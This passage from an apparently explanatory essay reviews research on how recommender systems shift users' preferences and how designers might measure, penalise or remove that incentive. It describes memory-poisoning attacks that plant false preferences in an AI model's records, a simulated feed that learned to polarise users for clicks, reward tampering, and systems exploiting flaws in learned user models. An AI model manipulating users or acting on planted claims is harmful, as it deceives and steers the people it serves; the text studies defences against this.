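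The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the liberal share of chosen videos fell by 12 percentage points, about as much as if they had picked at random from the menus. Political attitudes, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, barely changed. Most estimates were indistinguishable from zero, and the exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among one group of moderates, both in the same study. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Someone with only the viewing logs might have concluded that the recommendations had changed people's politics. In a further experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos that grew steadily more extreme, with no detectable effect on their attitudes. The four experiments had 8,883 participants.

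Experiments on real platforms last longer. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users, for example by showing posts in chronological order or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. Many people took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence.

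A later experiment suggests another explanation. In 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid users to stay for about seven weeks on whichever feed they were randomly assigned, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly enough to take someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. For example, 25% of those switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among the larger group who already used the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on attitudes.

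The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and users generally keep following those accounts after it is switched off. If years of algorithmic feeds had already shaped Meta's users in the same way, a change of feed in 2020 would have come too late to reveal the effect. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not capture.

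Researchers can also change a feed without the platform's cooperation by using a browser extension that reorders posts. Piccardi and colleagues (2024) did this on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, moving hostile partisan posts up or down. After ten days of seeing fewer of these posts, people felt about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, an effect the researchers compare in size to three years of change in American polarisation.

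*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives, which, for example, promoted posts that showed compassion and reasoning or added news from credible outlets. Averaged over the five alternatives, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the opposing one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and a broader index of polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations. The experiment had no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. It covered only desktop browsers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. The last survey drew only 3,739 responses, although Stray and colleagues found no significant difference between people who dropped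 out and those who stayed.

These induced shifts are small. The six-month experiment did not produce a larger shift than the ten-day one, though the two changed feeds and measured warmth in different ways. Nearly all of this evidence concerns politics, where many people have firm views, so tastes in music or hobbies may be easier to move.

### From weeks to years

A null result over a few weeks is good evidence against large, fast effects on the average person, such as half an hour of slanted recommendations radicalising typical viewers. It is much weaker evidence about effects over years, which depend on whether small shifts build up or wear off.

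Suppose that every seven weeks a system closes 0.5% of the remaining gap between a person's view and the view it promotes. If the gap starts at 1, the whole length of the scale, the first shift is 0.005. If the shifts last, as in the exposure equation of Curmei and colleagues, 77% of the gap closes over forty years, or about 297 such periods. If half of the accumulated shift wears off in each period, the total never exceeds 0.01. A seven-week study that can detect only shifts of 0.02 or more would probably find nothing in either case.

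Measuring people several times during exposure, and again after it stops, helps researchers see whether the shift is still growing, has levelled off or is fading. Even so, a six-month experiment covers only an eightieth of forty years. Short studies can also miss a small group of highly susceptible people, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

### When the system has changed instead

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade its users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos telling viewers that it was late. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a random 10% of its users, stopping for each user once one of the videos had appeared. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of those users with 100,000 others. Late-night use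 in the boosted group rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the boost had ended.

It would be natural to conclude that the videos had changed people, perhaps by giving them a taste for celebrities or late nights. Luo and colleagues argue that the main change was in the recommender. It had been showing some users less celebrity-related content than they would have liked, and because it showed them so little, it had few chances to discover the mistake. The campaign gave it new evidence, and it adjusted their feeds. To test this, the researchers split viewing into two parts:

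videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

The first part tracks what the system supplies, and the second tracks how people respond. After the campaign, recommendations moved towards categories such as games and anime, which were popular with people who liked celebrity content, and away from books and cars. The share of recommended videos that people played rose in almost every category, including those with little connection to celebrities. If the videos had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, the rise should have been concentrated in categories related to celebrities. The researchers think the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category.

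The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. The researchers could not observe the gap between the recommender's estimates and users' real preferences, and they had no survey of what users wanted. Over the following eight weeks, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% of its usual level, while the share for games rose by 3.9% of its usual level, which is a little odd if the recommender had mainly learned about an interest in celebrities. The videos may also have made people fonder of the platform in general, although viewing of live streams, which the campaign did not target, stayed the same. Because the recommender learns from everyone's behaviour, the campaign may also have affected the comparison group, which would make the measured effect too small.

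Extra late-night viewing in week eight could occur because the person's preferences changed or because the system learned more about preferences that had stayed the same. Freezing the recommender's estimates during a test would help separate these explanations, as would giving both groups the same fixed set of videos to choose from at the end. The distinction may blur over time, since months of extra gaming videos could create a taste for games.

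### When the record is wrong

Measuring drift also requires an accurate record of what the person wanted. An assistant might record that its user prefers detailed technical explanations, then six weeks later read a sentence asking for short summaries with no code. The user may have become a manager, may want brevity only for meetings, or may be joking. Someone else may have planted the sentence in a document the assistant was reading, an attack known as memory poisoning. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) presents a system designed to distinguish these cases.

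Simple rules trust whatever is most recent, or only what the user appears to have written. The paper proves a limit on any rule that looks only at the source of a new claim and at how long ago something last confirmed the old preference. Against the most damaging attacker,

P(accepting a planted claim) + P(rejecting a genuine change) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ measures how different planted claims and genuine changes look on those two features when the attacker imitates genuine changes as closely as possible. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. For one attacker, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.34, so the two error rates had to add up to at least 0.66.

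CAPTURE also uses the history of the conversation. For each new claim, it can keep the old preference, add a new one, limit a preference to one context, revise it, quarantine the claim, or ask the user. A quarantined claim does not affect answers and expires after 14 days unless something corroborates it. CAPTURE stores lasting, project-specific, and passing preferences in separate layers that fade at different speeds. A single remark cannot overwrite a lasting preference.

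In tests on synthetic conversations, planted preferences affected CAPTURE's answers in 11.5% of attacks, and CAPTURE followed 83.5% of genuine preference changes. For a filter that trusted only the user's own messages, the figures were 20.0% and 74.1%. When attackers had a copy of CAPTURE's trained model and adapted to it, their success rate rose to 24.7%, about the same as against the filter.

The researchers also recruited 40 people, who used a neutral assistant without lasting personalisation for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After each session, participants labelled the preferences that the software had extracted as genuine, temporary, specific to a context, or incorrect. The researchers then added six attacks to each person's conversations and replayed them to each system. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time against CAPTURE and 15% against the filter, a difference well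 within the margin of error. They succeeded 28% of the time against a system that simply replaced old claims with newer contradictory ones.

This test was easier than everyday use. Whenever CAPTURE asked a question, the participant's stored label supplied the answer, so CAPTURE never had to handle a careless reply. Participants did not label preferences that the software had missed, and the researchers wrote the attacks themselves.

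CAPTURE is also meant to establish whether the user really holds a new preference, whatever caused it, which is not what a drift researcher is trying to find out. Bob really does want conspiracy theories after his conversion, so CAPTURE should record that preference as genuine. CAPTURE can help keep a record accurate, but its working memory is a poor baseline because even a lasting preference keeps less than 3% of its weight after a year without confirmation. Measuring drift over decades requires dated copies of the user's preferences, with weights that do not decay, stored where the system cannot edit them.

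### One occupant, no comparison group

The occupant of a personal world could have an excellent record of her starting preferences and still have no comparison group for estimating how much they would have changed without the system, because nobody else lives in her world.

A designer could try simulating the occupant's life under another policy. Researchers have done something similar on YouTube with "counterfactual bots", which stand in for real users. The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds* reports that bots that only followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the corresponding users, which suggests that some of the demand came from the users themselves. Such bots can show what a system would have offered, but they have no tastes to change, so estimating how the occupant's preferences would have developed requires a user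 model that forecasts drift. Zielnicki and colleagues checked their model of Netflix viewing against a randomised experiment, and its predictions of how viewers switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the results. Nobody could run such a check on the forty years that an occupant would have spent under another policy.

If the occupant leaves for two months and her old interests return, her world was probably suppressing them. If nothing changes, the result is hard to interpret, because she may have developed her new preferences anyway, or the system may have changed her in ways that last, as X's algorithm apparently did through the accounts people followed. Decades of artificial friendships would probably have stronger lasting effects than a list of accounts. The place she visits will influence her too, so time away can't show what she would prefer without any influence.

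A researcher could also compare the occupant with herself by switching between two policies at random each month. The researcher would compare how much her preferences change during the months under each policy, since a lasting shift would carry over into every later measurement. Delayed effects would still blur the result. The sleep campaign affected behaviour for at least eight weeks, so a gap of a few weeks between policies might not be enough, and the system's estimate of her would also need resetting. The method would not detect the effects of anything both policies have in common, such as a life among artificial companions.

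It would also be very slow. Suppose the monthly change in her answers varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one policy moves her by an extra 0.02 a month. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need about 98 months on each policy, or 16 years in all. At that rate, 50 months on the stronger policy would be enough to move her from one end of the scale to the other. More precise measurements would shorten the wait, but a slow shift in one person could still go undetected for years.

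Comparing many occupants is more practical. An operator could assign policies at random across worlds, or decide by lottery who moves in this year and who waits, and then match each occupant with people who started out similar. The lottery matters because people who choose to enter a personal world probably differ from those who don't in ways that matching would miss. A waiting list allows a comparison with outside life, but only while people are willing to wait. If one model learns from all the worlds, its effects could also spread between groups. This is probably the best of the substitutes, though it still measures averages. The operator might find that occupants lose interest in their siblings faster than people on the waiting list do, but couldn't tell whether a particular woman would have drifted away from her sister anyway.

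## Penalising predicted preference shifts

If the operator of a feed could forecast how a new policy would change its readers, they could reject a harmful policy before anyone used it, or train a system to avoid unwanted changes. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues propose a way to do both. The operator trains a user model on people's past choices and uses it to simulate those people under the new policy. They then compare the simulated preferences with two baselines and add both comparisons to the training objective.

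### Forecasting a person's preferences

The method describes each item, and each person's preferences, as a list of numbers. Let uₜ be Maria's preferences at step t and xₜ the item she chooses. The value of the item to her, which the researchers call engagement, is

xₜ · uₜ

This means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results, so an item scores highly if it has a lot of what she likes.

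The operator knows which menus the feed offered and what Maria picked, but not uₜ. To work back from choices to preferences, the researchers assume a formula for how people choose:

P(choose x) ∝ (share of x on the menu) × exp(β x · uₜ)

Here β measures how consistently people pick what they like best. Suppose half the menu is wrestling, worth 0.5 to Maria, and half is cooking, worth 0. She picks wrestling 62% of the time if β is 1 and 88% of the time if β is 4.

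The user model is a neural network that takes a person's past menus and choices and estimates their next preferences, giving a probability for each possibility. The choice formula turns that estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit people's actual choices. The network thus learns from data how preferences change, which researchers had to specify themselves in earlier simulations.

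To forecast Maria's future under a new policy, the operator runs the policy to select a menu, uses the user model to predict the probability of each choice she could make, and draws one choice at random from those probabilities. The operator adds the menu and choice to her record as if they had happened, then repeats the process for as many steps as needed. The operator averages many runs to get the forecast.

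A forecast that starts from Maria's current preferences would miss any shift that earlier policies had already caused. The researchers therefore train a second network to infer her initial preferences from her later choices. A third network predicts how those initial preferences would have changed under a policy she never experienced.

### Turning the forecast into a penalty

One baseline is Maria's starting preferences, u₀, and the other is uₜʳⁿᵈ, the preferences she would have had at step t if the feed had picked items at random. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare her with someone who could take in all the available content and fully control how their own preferences developed. Random selection is a practical substitute because it at least stops the policy from choosing what she sees. No baseline is neutral, and the researchers use both partly to avoid relying on only one.

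For either baseline, written uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ, the measure of shift is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

where E is the average over simulated runs and xₜ is what Maria chose under the new policy. D is large when she enjoys her items much more than the baseline Maria would have enjoyed the same items. Training then maximises

Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ] − ν₁D(u₀) − ν₂D(uʳⁿᵈ)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two penalties. Collecting the terms gives

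Σₜ E[(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) xₜ · uₜ + ν₁ xₜ · u₀ + ν₂ xₜ · uₜʳⁿᵈ]

The experiments weighted the three terms equally, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to a third each. The penalised objective is therefore an equal mixture of the real-time, initial and natural shifts rewards, with random recommendations used to approximate life without the system. It inherits some of these rewards' problems. For example, the system might still push Derek into becoming a poet, because two of the three rewards favour it.

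D also does not quite measure how far someone's preferences have moved. Suppose preferences are directions on a compass, and the value of an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the person's preferences. Maria's preferences started at 0° and are now at 60°, and her feed shows her items at 30°. These items have a value of 0.87 under both her old and new preferences, so D is zero despite the shift. The penalty discourages serving a person in ways that her baseline self would dislike, but it can miss a change that leaves her old and new preferences with something in common. Carroll and colleagues note that designers could substitute another measure.

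### What the simulation found

The researchers tested the method on simulated people because nobody can observe a real person's true preferences to check a forecast. Each simulated person's preferences were a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. These preferences changed according to an adapted economic theory in which people move towards tastes that they expect the available content to satisfy. As in Maria's example, people with a higher β pick their favourites more consistently and so produce more engagement. β varied around the circle, peaking at 1 near 80° and at 4 near 270°. The researchers chose this set-up to give a system with a long horizon a reason to move people towards 270°.

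The researchers trained the user model on 10,000 simulated trajectories of ten steps each, holding back a quarter of them for checking. But in the first tests, they trained the recommenders directly on the simulated people, so errors in the user model could not affect the results. Under random recommendations, preferences drifted mostly towards 80°. The unpenalised long-horizon recommender drove them to the other side of the circle, and a myopic one had a similar but weaker effect. The table shows total scores, averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

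| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, scored by starting preferences | Same items, scored by preferences under random recommendations | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

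The penalty cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The researchers call this slight, but it would probably matter to a company that sells advertising. With the penalty, engagement was only about 8% lower than with the ordinary myopic recommender.

The combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05 with the penalty, but only the penalised system was trained to raise it. The rise shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that people were better off. The separate scores are more informative. Without the penalty, people ended up choosing items that had no net value by their starting preferences. With it, the items suited their starting preferences better than their current ones, by 6.21 to 5.28, which could be an early sign of lock-in to those starting preferences.

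### When the user model is wrong

A real operator would have to train the recommender on the user model and probably use the same model to judge the result. When the researchers trained the penalised system on the user model, it scored 15.52 with the simulated people themselves, slightly below 16.05. The method can therefore work with a learned model, at least over ten steps in a simple world.

The model was much less reliable for evaluating systems. It gave the unpenalised system trained in simulation a combined score of 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. Most of the error came from the comparison with random recommendations, which the model estimated at 1.48 instead of −1.83. This comparison is the hardest to get right because it depends on how people's preferences would have developed under a policy they did not experience. For the penalised system trained in the same way, the estimate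 of 15.15 was close to the true score. The model therefore made its largest error by overrating a system that an operator would most need to reject.

The model still ranked both penalised systems above both unpenalised ones, though it reversed the order of the two penalised systems, whose true scores were close. An operator could reasonably use such a model to choose between very different policies. Using it to release any policy that scores above a fixed threshold would be riskier.

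The choice formula is another source of error. If Maria picks wrestling 62% of the time, she might have a mild taste for it and choose fairly consistently, or a strong taste and choose more haphazardly. Doubling the value of wrestling and halving β gives the same 62%, so the researchers have to assume β before they can estimate her preferences. Their estimates remained good when the assumed β was somewhat inaccurate, but got worse as the error grew. They suggest watching for poor predictions of people's choices, which can reveal that the formula is wrong.

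Sometimes the predictions will look fine even though the person has a distorted view of her experiences. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a person can behave exactly like an undistorted person in different circumstances. Suppose Maria notices only half of her good experiences. One café pleases her on 80% of visits and another on 40%, but she notices being pleased on only 40% and 20%. She will try them out and settle on a favourite exactly like an unbiased person whom the cafés really do please on 40% and 20% of visits. An observer who sees only her choices can only guess which of these people she is, however long they watch.

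The proof assumes a fixed distortion and a particular way of learning from experience, so it does not cover every bias. For confirmation bias, where people discount bad experiences with something they already expect to like, Biechy and colleagues describe a test in which the observer makes a person's favourite option fail several times in a row. A biased person keeps choosing it after an unbiased person would have given up. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening remains an open question. The test might also change the person's preferences, which is what the method is meant to prevent.

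A user model that predicts choices well but treats people as fixed can make a penalty useless, as Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show. Their recommender never offers harmful content, but a user who rejects its suggestions may find some elsewhere. If h is the chance that such a user picks something harmful,

P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × h

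The system maximises P(click) − λP(harm), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If h is fixed, the way to reduce harm is to get more clicks, which the system already tries to do. The most clickable recommendations are then best for every λ, so raising the penalty doesn't change what the user sees. If recommendations can change tastes, and tastes can change h, the best recommendations may no longer be the most clickable ones.

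The researchers tested this with 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres, using real film ratings to set initial tastes and equations to simulate users' reactions. A film counted as harmful if a parental guide rated it "severe". For science fiction, the policy that treated tastes as fixed led to harmful choices 5.4% of the time and clicks 74.9% of the time. A policy that accounted for changing tastes cut harmful choices to 3.7% and raised clicks to 81.2%. The penalty was on harmful choices rather than drift, but the result suggests that steering people less harmfully need not reduce engagement if there is something else they would enjoy.

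### A limit instead of a penalty

Kanwal and Tran would put a hard limit on a system's influence. Let θₜ be a person's preferences at step t, π the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy. With d as some measure of distance, the divergence at step t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

This is the gap between the person's average predicted preferences under the two policies. A policy is admissible only if

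Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δₘₐₓ for every t

where B is a budget for the whole period and δₘₐₓ is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

Because the sum counts the gap again at every step, a gap of 0.05 that lasts twenty weeks uses as much of the budget as a gap of 0.2 that lasts five. A passing enthusiasm uses little of the budget, but any permanent gap will eventually use up a fixed budget, so designers have to choose B with a particular period in mind.

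Kanwal and Tran present δₘₐₓ as a limit on how fast preferences may shift, but it caps only the size of the gap, so a system could reach the cap in a single week. Limiting the speed would require comparing Δ(t) with Δ(t − 1). Because the formula compares averages, it could also miss a policy equally likely to turn Bob into a left-wing or a right-wing fanatic. Measuring the distance for each simulated future before averaging would detect such a policy.

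A penalty deters the system from shifting a user's preferences only if it exceeds the reward the system gains from the shift. Suppose increasing Maria's interest in scandals by 0.1 incurs a penalty of two points and brings in one extra click, worth one point. The system leaves her interest alone. If a more enticing kind of scandal comes along and the same shift brings in three extra clicks, the system makes the shift, even though the penalty is unchanged. A limit of 0.1 would hold in both cases, but it gives the system no reason to stay well below it, because a shift of 0.09 incurs no penalty. Designers could combine the two by penalising every shift and forbidding large ones.

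A limit on predicted preference shifts would still rely on a user model. If the model underestimates shifts by half, a limit of 0.1 allows an actual shift of 0.2. Kanwal and Tran have not tested the limit in an experiment.

### Facebook's experiment

The closest thing to a live test comes from Facebook. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) starts with a mathematical model in which a user's real chance of liking an item is always slightly more extreme than the recommender's estimate. If the recommender estimates a 60% chance that one of the least impressionable simulated users will like a video, the real chance is about 66%. Once the estimate reaches 66%, the real chance is about 73%.

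In this model, the recommender's estimate of the user's preferences provably never settles. It grows more extreme with every update, unless the recommender starts with no information about what the user likes. This follows fairly directly from assuming that the user's preferences always stay ahead of the recommender's estimate, so the proof does not show that real users behave this way. In one simulation, users were drawn to a kind of problematic content that made up only 0.1% of what was available, and the recommender still offered them more and more of it. Updating the recommender's estimates more slowly weakened the effect.

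Facebook could not easily change how its real video recommender learned, so the live test used a simpler method. The researchers selected users for whom videos with borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed, had averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For half of these users, the recommender multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, so these videos were much less likely to appear. The test ran for three weeks, with about 37,000 users in each group.

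The treated users saw progressively fewer of these videos than the comparison group, and their likes, comments and other interactions with all content rose by up to 2%. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, a company blog post (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), gives the increase as 2% rather than "up to 2%".

The experiment did not test a drift penalty, because the recommender did not forecast anyone's preferences. The researchers reduced one kind of content based on what people had already seen. They measured what users saw and how much they interacted, but not what users wanted. Users may have lost some of their taste for the videos, or they may never have liked them as much as their clicks suggested. The experiment does show that reducing a type of content people click on does not always reduce overall engagement.

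No live test of a penalty on predicted preference shifts appears to have been published. *PIE* (2023) describes a four-week test on Facebook Watch in which the recommender deliberately explored new interests. This spread people's viewing more evenly across topics, but the results cover viewing and engagement, not whether people's preferences had moved away from a baseline. More recent proposals still rely on simulated users. Livella, Bolis and colleagues, for example, use them to study a component that maximises engagement paired with one that discourages excessively long sessions.

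### Forecasting a life in a personal world

The simulated people in the 2022 study made ten choices each, but an occupant might live in a personal world for forty years, so small forecasting errors could add up. If a user model underestimates her drift by 0.001 a month on a scale from 0 to 1, and the errors simply add, the forecast will be off by 0.48 after 480 months. Random, independent errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical error of about 0.02. Consistent errors are therefore the main danger, and they could grow faster than this because the model treats its own predictions as part of her record.

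An operator could correct the forecast of the occupant's actual preferences by asking her each month what she wants, but this would not check the baseline forecast. The operator could shorten both forecasts by resetting the baseline to her current preferences each year. But a system allowed to shift her preferences by 0.05 a year could then move them from one end of the scale to the other in twenty years without breaking its limit.

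The user model would also have little relevant data to learn from. The method relies on records of many people under varied policies, and no such records would exist for the first occupants. Data from feeds would not show how someone changes after decades among artificial friends.

Random content is a questionable baseline even for a feed, because in simulations random selection shifts preferences too. It is harder to define for a system that can generate anything, because there is no stock of existing items to pick from. The designer would have to decide what kinds of events are possible and how likely each one is. If a generated world drew its events independently each morning, its occupant could not keep a friend, finish an apprenticeship or see the consequences of a quarrel. The designer could learn very little from her preferences there about an ordinary life without the system. A better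 baseline might be a world with stable places and characters that follows fixed rules and does not adapt to her responses, though the designer would still have to choose the rules.

A powerful system could also find flaws in the user model. Tomašev and colleagues cite research from 2023 showing that when a system optimises too hard against a learned model of reward, its score on the model stops reflecting its real performance. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and the user model's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. A search for the highest score will pick a policy that looks about 3.2 points better than it is. In the 2022 simulation, the penalised system showed no sign of this, since its true score was slightly higher than the model's estimate. But that system chose from only six kinds of menu, and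 a system that could rewrite an occupant's whole environment would have far more policies to search.

Some of those policies would change the occupant in ways that the user model does not represent. If the model tracks her taste in music, work and food, the system could avoid the penalty on all three while making her dependent on her artificial friends. Her choices might also hide a shift. She would look unchanged if she kept visiting her sister only because the system had made everything else dull that day.

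To make such flaws harder to exploit, designers could train several user models on different data and have the system act on the most pessimistic forecast, or allow it only small departures from policies people have already lived under. They could also have outsiders measure the occupant's preferences in ways that play no part in training. The system would still gain from any influence the forecasts missed, because a penalty does not remove the incentive to steer her.

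## Removing the system's incentive to steer preferences

A penalty on predicted shifts doesn't remove the system's incentive to steer people. Designers could instead score the system by the preferences people had before it influenced them. Suppose training scored every article in Maria's feed by the interests she had before she saw any celebrity scandals. With the invented click rates from earlier, each scandal would count as 0.2 of a click, however much she came to like them. Ten scandals would score 2, compared with 4 for the varied mix, and twenty would score 4, compared with 8. Training over a longer horizon would no longer favor hooking her on scandals, because the feed would get no credit for clicks that came from her new taste.

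With this approach, designers only have to decide which preferences the system should not use as a means to more reward. They do not have to specify which preferences are good. Maria can still change, including through the feed's influence.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Researchers look for such incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what directly affects what. In Maria's case, two paths lead from an article to clicks:

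article → next click

article → Maria's interests → later clicks

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proved that a system can have a control incentive over something only if a causal path runs from the system's action, through that thing, to its reward. The online explainer *incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who would like to control the weather because he cares about his grass, but has no control incentive over it because nothing he does affects the weather.

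If there is no such path, designers can rule the incentive out. If there is one, they need numbers to tell whether the incentive is real. Let U be the total reward under the best policy, and let X_d be the value that X would have had if the system had taken some other action d. Roughly, the system has a control incentive over X if

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

for some d, and if this holds for every policy that is tied for best. In Maria's case, the best policy over ten articles is to show her scandals, which earns 6.2 clicks. If she saw the same scandals but kept the interests she would have had on the mix, she would click only twice. The feed therefore has a control incentive over her interests.

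The test concerns whether steering users' preferences would help the system score higher on its objective. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this incentive from intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy. A feed can have a control incentive but never act on it, because training never led it to discover that steering preferences would raise its score.

### A feed that learned to polarise

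Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning algorithm would discover that it could steer users' preferences. Their simulated feed recommended 30 posts to one user at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each of the five users had a hidden probability of clicking on posts from each source. The strongly left-wing user started at 40% for left-wing posts and 10% for each of the others. Drawing on studies of social media, the researchers assumed that a post from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

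Under that assumption, the feed can get more clicks by shifting a user's preferences. Showing the strongly left-wing user only left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. If k right-wing posts were enough to take that user to the maximum, showing those first would get an average of 0.1k + 0.75(30 − k) clicks, which is more than 12 as long as k is 16 or less.

The feed used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. The researchers chose a simple version because it provably converges on the best policy. The feed learned a three-phase strategy for partisan users. It identified the user's side during about the first quarter of the session. During the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, although these got few clicks. It then switched to the user's own side, whose posts now got more clicks.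 It used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training. It mostly recommended centrist posts to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows that a learning algorithm can find and use such an effect, not that real feeds have one. The gain was also modest. A crude policy that recommended at random for the first ten posts, then stuck with the source that had the best click rate, earned a similar reward. The researchers take this as a sign that safer policies were available and the algorithm did not adopt them. The comparison is imperfect because about a third of those random posts would have come from a partisan user's opposing side, slightly polarising that user too.

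### Why remedies for reward tampering do not carry over

Reward tampering happens when a system interferes with how its own reward is calculated, and researchers have proposed several remedies. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these remedies do not work in cases like Maria's, where the user's clicks act as a kind of reward. Her feed earns one point per click both before and after it hooks her. The scoring rule stays the same while Maria, who is part of the feed's environment, changes.

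This difference matters because several of the remedies assume that the hidden standard of success does not affect what the system observes next. In a feed, the hidden standard corresponds to the user's interests, which affect the next observation, whether she clicks. A designer could break the link by hiding every sign of success from the system, but then the system could not learn what she likes.

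One remedy that could carry over in principle is for the designer to build an explicit model of Maria's preferences, freeze it, and reward the feed for the clicks the model predicts instead of the clicks she gives. Kasirzadeh and Evans see two unsolved problems with this approach. The model has to be detailed enough to stand in for a person, and to avoid lock-in it has to allow for changes that the feed did not cause, such as an interest in politics that Maria picks up from a friend. Updating the model from her clicks would capture those changes, but it would also capture any that the feed caused.

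### Scoring actions by a default course

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the frozen model into a more general method. They divide the environment into two parts. The delicate part, z, is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's preferences may be. The rest, s, is anything the system may legitimately influence to earn reward. Ordinary training maximises

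Σₜ E[R(aₜ, sₜ, zₜ)]

where R is the reward for action a. A path-specific objective replaces the person's actual preferences with a default course, z̄:

Σₜ E[R(aₜ, sₜ, z̄ₜ)]

Here s also develops as it would if preferences had followed the default course. The score therefore excludes any reward gained through changed preferences. For this to work, the default course must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly. The researchers suggest three ways to set the default course.

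| Default course | What the designer needs | Version in the recommender test |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences as they would develop under a trusted policy | A good simulation of the person and the system together | Random recommendations |
| Preferences following a rule for natural change | Knowledge of how preferences usually develop | Each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more appealing at every step |
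| Preferences held at a recorded value | A record, and little expected change | Each user's starting preferences |

The trusted policy is the most principled choice and the most demanding. The third method, which includes frozen preference models, is the easiest to build. The designer can freeze preferences permanently on the first day, or record them again before each decision and hold them fixed only while scoring that decision. Recording them again reduces lock-in, but the new baseline then includes any shift the system has already caused.

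An example from the paper shows the effect of recording them afresh. An agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short route would earn 10, but somebody is standing on the path. The agent can push that person into a river and then take the short route.

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores its options as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Under that scoring, pushing doesn't clear the short way, so the agent goes round and collects 1. A large enough penalty for pushing would also have worked here, but only because everyone can agree that pushing people into rivers is bad and say how bad it is. The method is meant for cases where designers can't make those judgments.

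The agent still responds to what has happened, so if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it occasionally pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. Similarly, a feed that hooked Maria on scandals by accident would then show her more of them because she now likes them. The system has no incentive to cause or reverse the change.

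### Estimating clicks that nobody gave

Unlike the agent by the river, which can see where the person is standing, a recommender cannot observe how Maria would have responded with her old interests. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes a path-specific objective that rewards a recommender for the clicks a user would have given after seeing inert posts, which don't change opinions. No experiment can measure those clicks without further assumptions, because a user sees either the inert posts or the real ones. Carey points to the user model that Carroll and colleagues built for their drift penalty as one way to supply the assumptions. The objective would then inherit that model's errors.

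Those errors can restore the incentive that designers thought they had removed. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) imagine a game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent carrying an expensive mace. The player loses, overrates the mace and buys one, although a cheaper sword is just as good. To stop this, the designers have the system choose opponents based on what the player would have bought with her original opinion of the weapons.

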